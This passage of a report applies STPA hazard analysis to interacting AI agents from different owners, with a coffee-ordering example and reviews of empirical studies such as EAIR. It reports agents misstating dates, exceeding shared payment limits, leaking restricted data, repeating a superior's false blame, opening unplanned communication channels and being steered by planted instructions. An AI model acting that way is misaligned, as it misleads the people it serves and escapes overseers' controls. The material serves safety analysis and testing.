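| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 days early | 0 days | 2 days before the café needs it |
| 2 | 4 days early | 2 days | 2 days before |
| 3 | 6 days early | 4 days | 2 days before |
| 5 | 10 days early | 8 days | 2 days before |
| 6, with a new buyer agent | On the true date | 10 days | 10 days after the café needs it |

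For five orders, the coffee arrives when the café wants it, so nobody has reason to check the dates. Then the café replaces its agent with one that states the true date, and runs out of coffee. Testing the new agent alone would not reveal the problem, nor would testing it with a fresh copy of the supplier agent, because the copy would not have learned to deliver late.

#### Constraints and their owners

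| Constraint | Who can enforce it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders must give the month as a word and the quantity in kilograms | Marketplace | Its software rejects other orders |
| Before an order becomes binding, each agent must restate the date, weight and total price, and the two statements must match | Marketplace | Its software compares the statements and holds the order if they differ |
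| Either side may cancel within two days. After that, both must agree | The agreement that both companies accept | The marketplace does not release the payment before the two days are over, and its dispute process settles the rest |
| The buyer agent must not count on a delivery until the two statements match | Café | Software outside the agent updates the stock forecast |
| The supplier agent must ask a person before it sets aside far more than a customer usually orders | Roaster | Software blocks the reservation |
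| The buyer agent must state the date on which the café wants delivery | Café | The manager compares the dates on the orders with the café's plans |
| No buyer may order far more than usual when stock is low | Marketplace | Its software limits the size of orders |

Several of these constraints are adapted from controls that Reid and colleagues recommend: a shared vocabulary, formats that the infrastructure enforces, a structured confirmation before a deal, and a period in which people can still intervene. They warn that agents can read a field differently even when the format is compulsory. The confirmation can catch this, but it has to use a different form from the order. If both agents repeat "18, 03-07-2026", their statements match and the misunderstanding goes undetected. If one writes "Saturday 7 March, 18 kilograms, $360" and the other writes "Friday 3 July, 180 kilograms, $3,600",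 simple software can detect the mismatch and stop the order.

The marketplace is responsible for the most constraints because all orders pass through it, as they did through the exchange in the flash crash. It also has a reason to enforce them, since it loses money and customers over disputes. It may be less eager to limit large orders if it earns a commission on each sale. The roaster has a similar conflict of interest over unusually large orders, so the café should not rely on the roaster to check them.

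#### Tests and signals

| Assumption | Test or signal | Who responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents read dates and quantities in the same way | A joint test with trial orders | The marketplace, before it admits an agent |
| Neither agent has changed since the test | A notice whenever a company changes its agent's model or instructions | The marketplace repeats the test |
| The dates on the orders are the real ones | The gap between the promised and actual delivery dates, order by order | The managers of the café and the roaster |
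| Buyers' agents will not all order at once | The number of orders in the hour after stock runs low | The marketplace limits orders |

The trial orders need carefully chosen dates. With 25 March, the buyer agent would write 03-25-2026, and the supplier agent would reject it because there is no month 25. The same would happen on the 221 days of the year that fall after the 12th of a month. On 12 more days, such as 5 May, both readings give the same date. On the remaining 132 days, or 36% of the year, the supplier agent would accept the wrong date without raising an error. A tester who chose 5 May would see the order go through correctly and conclude that the agents agree on the date format.

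The trial should also pair each agent with a copy of itself for comparison. If two buyer agents agree on the date, two supplier agents agree, and the mixed pair does not, the cause is a difference between the buyer and supplier agents rather than a general weakness at reading orders. Neither the trial nor the comparison would catch the growing delays in the second scenario, so the gap between promised and actual dates needs its own signal. In that scenario, the gap would have reached eight days by the fifth order, while the coffee was still arriving on time.

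Without a marketplace, the café would lose most of the constraints in the table. It could still write the month as a word, state the weight and the total price, and not count on a delivery until the roaster had confirmed all three in its own words. If the roaster's agent could not do that, the café's manager could phone the roaster.

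## How well such an analysis predicts harm

The coffee order can't be used to test whether a hazard analysis predicts harm, because the test requires analysts who don't know what will go wrong with the system they are given. A few researchers have run such tests of ordinary STPA on aircraft and industrial systems, but there seems to be no such study of separately designed AI agents.

### Comparisons with earlier analyses

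Johnson and Kopeikin each compared their extension of STPA with an existing analysis. Johnson examined how to fit unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. The official safety work included a functional hazard analysis, in which analysts list what a system is supposed to do and work out what happens if it fails to do it. Using STPA-Coordination, Johnson found additional scenarios in which poor coordination creates a hazard, and made additional recommendations. Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly as a team, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

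In both cases, the person who invented the extension also used it and judged the comparison. Analysts who examine a system a second time are likely to find something new, whatever method they use. To credit the extension with the extra findings, another team would have to spend the same number of hours repeating the older method. Comparing the two lists also cannot show which of the extra entries describe real dangers.

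### Analysts who did not know the answer

Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas (2022) ran a blind study, which MIT summarises in its list of STPA research. Two qualified teams analysed the same real system, one using STPA and the other using HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), the standard method in the process industries. A HAZOP team goes through a plant and asks what happens if a flow, pressure or temperature departs from its design value. The system had flaws that had already led to a costly incident, but neither team knew about them. The STPA team recommended changes that would have prevented the incident, and the HAZOP team missed those changes.

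Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a project in which specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, ICAO and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. The participants learned which flaws had come to light in service only after they had finished their analysis. They had found real flaws in design, requirements and operation that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

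Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. This is weaker evidence, because the causes of the aircraft's two crashes were well known in aviation by then.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted its staff to be able to review STPA analyses that companies submit. According to the summary on MIT's list, staff who learned the method in workshops used it to find real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked.

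In all three studies, people who did not invent STPA used it successfully. Two of the studies were blind, so hindsight does not explain their success, as it might for analyses of past accidents such as the one of Überlingen.

However, Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, is an author of all three studies. The groups in the aviation project also differed in more than their method, because the participants were in a project about STPA, while the standard analyses came from the ordinary work of companies and regulators. A more convincing test would have outsiders compare the methods and give each team equal time.

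The two blind studies also used systems with known flaws, so they show that STPA can find real flaws, but not how often it flags systems that would never have caused harm.

### Long lists and real incidents

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how long an analysis can get. A small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types for every control action, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each unsafe control action. If one of the 320 scenarios occurs, the analyst can fairly say that the method predicted it, but the prediction would have been little help to a company that could fix only ten.

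Suppose a system has ten different incidents in a year, and two teams had each listed scenarios beforehand:

| | Scenarios listed | Incidents foreseen | Share of incidents foreseen | Share of scenarios that came true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First team | 320 | 9 | 90% | 3% |
| Second team | 20 | 5 | 50% | 25% |

The first team's list is better for deciding what to monitor, while the second team's is better for deciding what to fix first. Studies that compare only the hazards found with each method would favour the first team.

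A good analysis can still have a low figure in the last column. STPA is designed to find worst cases, most of which will never happen. The analysis can also lead to fixes that make its scenarios less likely. If the shop's payment service starts rejecting double refunds, the double-refund scenario will look like a false alarm.

### Probabilities, analysts and cost

Probabilities would help rank such a list, but STPA does not provide any. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* explains why they are hard to estimate for the risk of people losing control of AI systems inside a company. Analysts have no established way to divide such an event into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature tests of a model's tendency to misbehave.

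*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) adds that standard probabilistic methods rest on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents. A precise probability can therefore mislead if the calculation leaves out the most important cause, such as the Patriot battery's response to a Tornado jet that did not identify itself.

There is good reason to distrust some estimates of how likely a hazard is, but people still have to choose which hazards to fix. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in an MIT thesis, rank STPA's findings by how effective the available safeguards are, which avoids guessing how likely each hazard is. With AI agents, developers can also run a scenario many times and count the failures.

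Another objection is that two analysts may reach different results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts this, since analysts have to judge which losses matter, where the system ends and what counts as a controller. It argues that STPA makes these judgements visible, so others can check them.

A second team can give a rough idea of how many hazards an analysis has missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, there are 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, so they missed ten. The real number missed is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the obvious hazards.

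The work an analysis takes depends on what the analyst counts. Raeisdanaei and colleagues say that the number of entries can grow exponentially. In ordinary STPA, however, their example gives 16 scenarios for each control action, so doubling the number of control actions only doubles the number of scenarios. The number of unsafe combinations of control actions does grow exponentially, so Kopeikin groups them.

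Another reason systems with many owners take more work is that no single person can describe the whole system. Leveson, Thomas and two colleagues (2023) applied STPA to the exchange of medical laboratory data in the United States. They interviewed fifty people from government agencies, laboratories, healthcare organisations and industry to draw the control structure, then identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causes. They traced persistent problems to interactions between the parts. The study shows that STPA can cover a system with no single owner, but that many interviews would be impractical for two companies that want to connect their agents within a week.

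The aviation regulators' specialists described existing methods as burdensome and thought that STPA could reduce costs. This was their opinion and not a measurement.

### Behaviour that nobody can list

Nobody can list everything a trained model might do. STPA partly avoids this problem by starting from an agent's control actions, which are often easier to list than its behaviour. For example, an agent that can only send messages and issue refunds has two control actions, and the analyst can ask when each would be unsafe without predicting what the agent will choose.

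This reply is much weaker for an agent that can run any command on a computer. OpenAI's agents used requests to a software service to send messages, but an analyst's list would probably have described those requests as installing software. The adapted method's search for unplanned channels would have helped more than a longer list of commands.

In 2024, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, including a text-to-image model, which can produce an enormous variety of outputs. They carried out the analyses themselves, recorded what they had to adapt, and wrote a guideline called PHASE for people with no training in system safety. Four people tested an early draft. Because the researchers studied how STPA's steps translate to AI and what an analyst gains from them, their work is evidence that the method is usable, but not that its predictions are accurate.

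*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combines STPA with two other methods, applied to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally:

| Method | What the analyst examines | Kind of problem found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Documents that describe how a system should work | Responsibilities and feedback that the documents leave out |
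| STPA | Controllers, control actions and feedback | Interventions that come too late to work |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Everyday variation in how people and machines do their work | Safeguards that gradually become weaker |

The other two methods would be useful for separately owned agents. A shop that cannot inspect a bank's agent could apply STECA to whatever the bank publishes and record each gap as a question. FRAM suits problems that build up without any single bad decision, such as the coffee deliveries that arrived later and later while the requested times got earlier.

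The analysis relied on public documents and a simplified model of the company, so its findings are illustrative. It also excluded FMEA and fault trees from the start because they trace accidents to failed parts. That choice was reasonable, but the analysis therefore cannot show that those methods would have found less.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could reduce the work that large analyses take. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' method, engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, up to 50 at a time, and the engineers discard the bad ones.

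In earlier studies, about half or less of what older models wrote was correct. A later tool using GPT-4o was much more accurate, but the test used an example from the STPA handbook, which GPT-4o may have read in training. Counting how many entries an engineer accepts also doesn't show which hazards the model left out. Current models may be more accurate and miss fewer hazards than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

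*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to such a tool, treating the language model, the software that checks its work and the engineer in charge as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Tampering would matter if another company supplied the description of its own agent, since that description could contain planted instructions like those on Moltbook.

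From these hazards they derived eight rules for governing the tool, to go with 21 rules about how it should write an analysis. They then asked the tool to analyse its own design and checked how many of the rules it arrived at:

| Models | Rules about writing an analysis | Rules about governing the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| A weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

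The choice of model clearly matters. However, the scores came from a program that counted a rule as found if the text contained certain wording, and an AI judge agreed with that program only moderately (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump in the scores disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings, which is a good reason to be wary of a single run by any language model.

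The tool prevents the human error of skipping tedious parts of the table. Its software creates an empty entry for each of the four types under every control action, and the language model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply. But the model lists the controllers and control actions without a template, so a link it overlooks there never gets an entry. In several of the eight cases the overlooked link was the main problem, so people should check the control structure most carefully.

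Tetteh and colleagues also show how hard it is to measure whether two analysts agree. The first version of their measure compared different models' labels for controllers, and showed complete disagreement when the models had only used different names. Comparing shared words worked better, but comparing meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches. Differences in wording could also explain some of the apparent disagreement between human analysts.

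### Running the agents

Developers can also run the agents together and see what happens. Engineers have long simulated systems of systems, large systems made of separately built ones. Poh, Leveson and Neogi (2024) object that the simulations used to compare designs for air traffic management are hard to apply early, when changes are still cheap, and give little help in finding new designs. They use STPA at that stage instead.

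Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend that an organisation test agents in stages, starting with simulations, where mistakes are harmless, and gradually letting the agents do things that could cause harm. Along the way, it should study records of real operation, compare the agents with a suitable baseline and have people try to make them fail. No single test is reliable enough, so the organisation should look for agreement between several.

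Australia's Gradient Institute developed this advice for organisations that control all the agents involved, and left agents with separate owners to future work. Its six types of failure still include several that occurred in the eight cases, such as agents having false beliefs about each other and similar models all making the same mistake.

A simulation can show how often a known problem occurs, which STPA cannot. But a simulation contains only the links its builders include. If OpenAI had simulated its test with a separate software service for every agent, no message board could have appeared. Doing an STPA first can show the builders which shared services to reproduce.

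### EAIR: permitted actions that together break a rule

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often agents in simulated company workflows break a rule that no single agent is responsible for. In one workflow, five customer-service agents can each compensate the same customer up to a limit, and their combined payments must not exceed $40 a quarter. If three agents each pay $15 in a quarter, each may stay within its own limit, but the total is $45.

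A broken rule counts as an interaction failure only if the record of the run shows where the agents interacted, how that interaction contributed to the violation, and which steps support the conclusion. This requirement addresses Yang and colleagues' warning about blaming interaction too readily.

Ma and colleagues tested five workflows, each with ten models from seven developers. The five main experiments had 1,020 runs, and smaller additional tests brought the total to 1,158.

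| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several agents compensate one customer | Their payments together exceed the shared limit | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| An agent investigates an incident after a vice president with power over it has blamed a supplier | It wrongly blames the supplier | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Agents pass on the status of a requested discount | The email to the customer misstates whether anyone has approved or submitted it | 38 of 150 (25%) |
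| One agent asks a specialist agent for information on a person's behalf | The person receives information they may not see | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Agents bid to review a contract | The work goes to an agent without the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 (62%) |

Ma and colleagues built the workflows to make these failures possible, so the percentages do not show how often such failures happen in real companies. The differences between conditions are more informative. When an intern rather than the vice president blamed the supplier, the investigating agent repeated the false claim in only 1.7% of runs. Agents under stronger pressure to perform paid customers more and checked past payments less often.

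No model was safest in every workflow. Llama 3.3 disclosed restricted information least often, in 11% of runs, but sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 88%. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that does well in one workflow will do well in the others.

Several agents have authority over the same money, so an analyst using STPA could have predicted the first failure from a diagram, but not that it would happen in 78% of runs.

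The fourth workflow shows a more serious problem for STPA. The specialist agent had a link it could use to ask what the person was allowed to see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs. An analyst who saw that link in the diagram and did not run the agents might have considered the danger dealt with.

Some failures never reached the final result. In the discount workflow, incorrect information appeared during a handover in 96 cases, and a later step caught it in 60 of them. Checking only the final email would therefore miss most of the mistakes, but a hazard analysis that ignored the later steps would overstate the harm.

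Ma and colleagues also built an AI auditor that reads the record of a finished run and explains what went wrong. Of 100 runs, 44 contained a known failure, and the auditor found all 44. When they used Grok 4.20 Reasoning as the auditor, it found only 18. These results are evidence of how well the auditor diagnoses failures, not of whether it can predict them.

Another agent then repaired the workflows. For example, it changed the fourth to pass the person's permissions along with the request. Each repaired workflow was run 20 more times, and the original failure occurred in three of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. This is encouraging, but 20 runs per repair with one model is a small test. A workflow that still failed 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs. The auditor also reported 30 other possible problems in the new runs, so a workflow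 that passes the test for one hazard may still have others.

All the workflows belonged to one simulated company, which could change any part of them and give the auditor complete records. A shop and a bank could do the same only if they agreed to share records and test their agents together.

### The missing study

None of these studies asked analysts to predict what a group of AI agents would do and then waited to see if they were right. Such a study could work as follows:

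1. Before a company deploys its agents, several teams receive the same documents and the same number of hours. One uses the adapted STPA, one ordinary STPA, one FMEA, and one no formal method.
2. Each team ranks its scenarios and states what would count as each one coming true. An outside body stores the lists so that nobody can change them.
3. The company records incidents and near misses for a year.
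4. Judges who do not know which team wrote which list match the scenarios with the incidents.

Each team would get two scores, the share of incidents it foresaw and the share of its top 20 scenarios that came true. The limit of 20 would keep a team from winning by listing everything. Including ordinary STPA would show how much the additions for separately designed agents contribute, which the comparisons by Johnson and Kopeikin could not show.

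The study would need many companies. If one method predicts 70% of incidents and another 50%, researchers need roughly 100 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting near misses would help, because they are more common than losses.

Predictions about serious hazards are harder to test, because a company that has been warned should act before anybody is hurt, and the prediction then cannot come true. The outside body could pass on urgent warnings and have testers try those scenarios in a simulation, where nobody is hurt if the prediction is correct.

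Researchers could start with a smaller version based on workflows like those of Ma and colleagues. They would describe new workflows to the teams, ask which rules the agents will break and how often, and then run the agents. The workflows would have to be new because people may have read about the old ones, and language models may have been trained on text about them. This version would take weeks instead of a year, but it could not test whether analysts foresee links that the workflows' designers missed.
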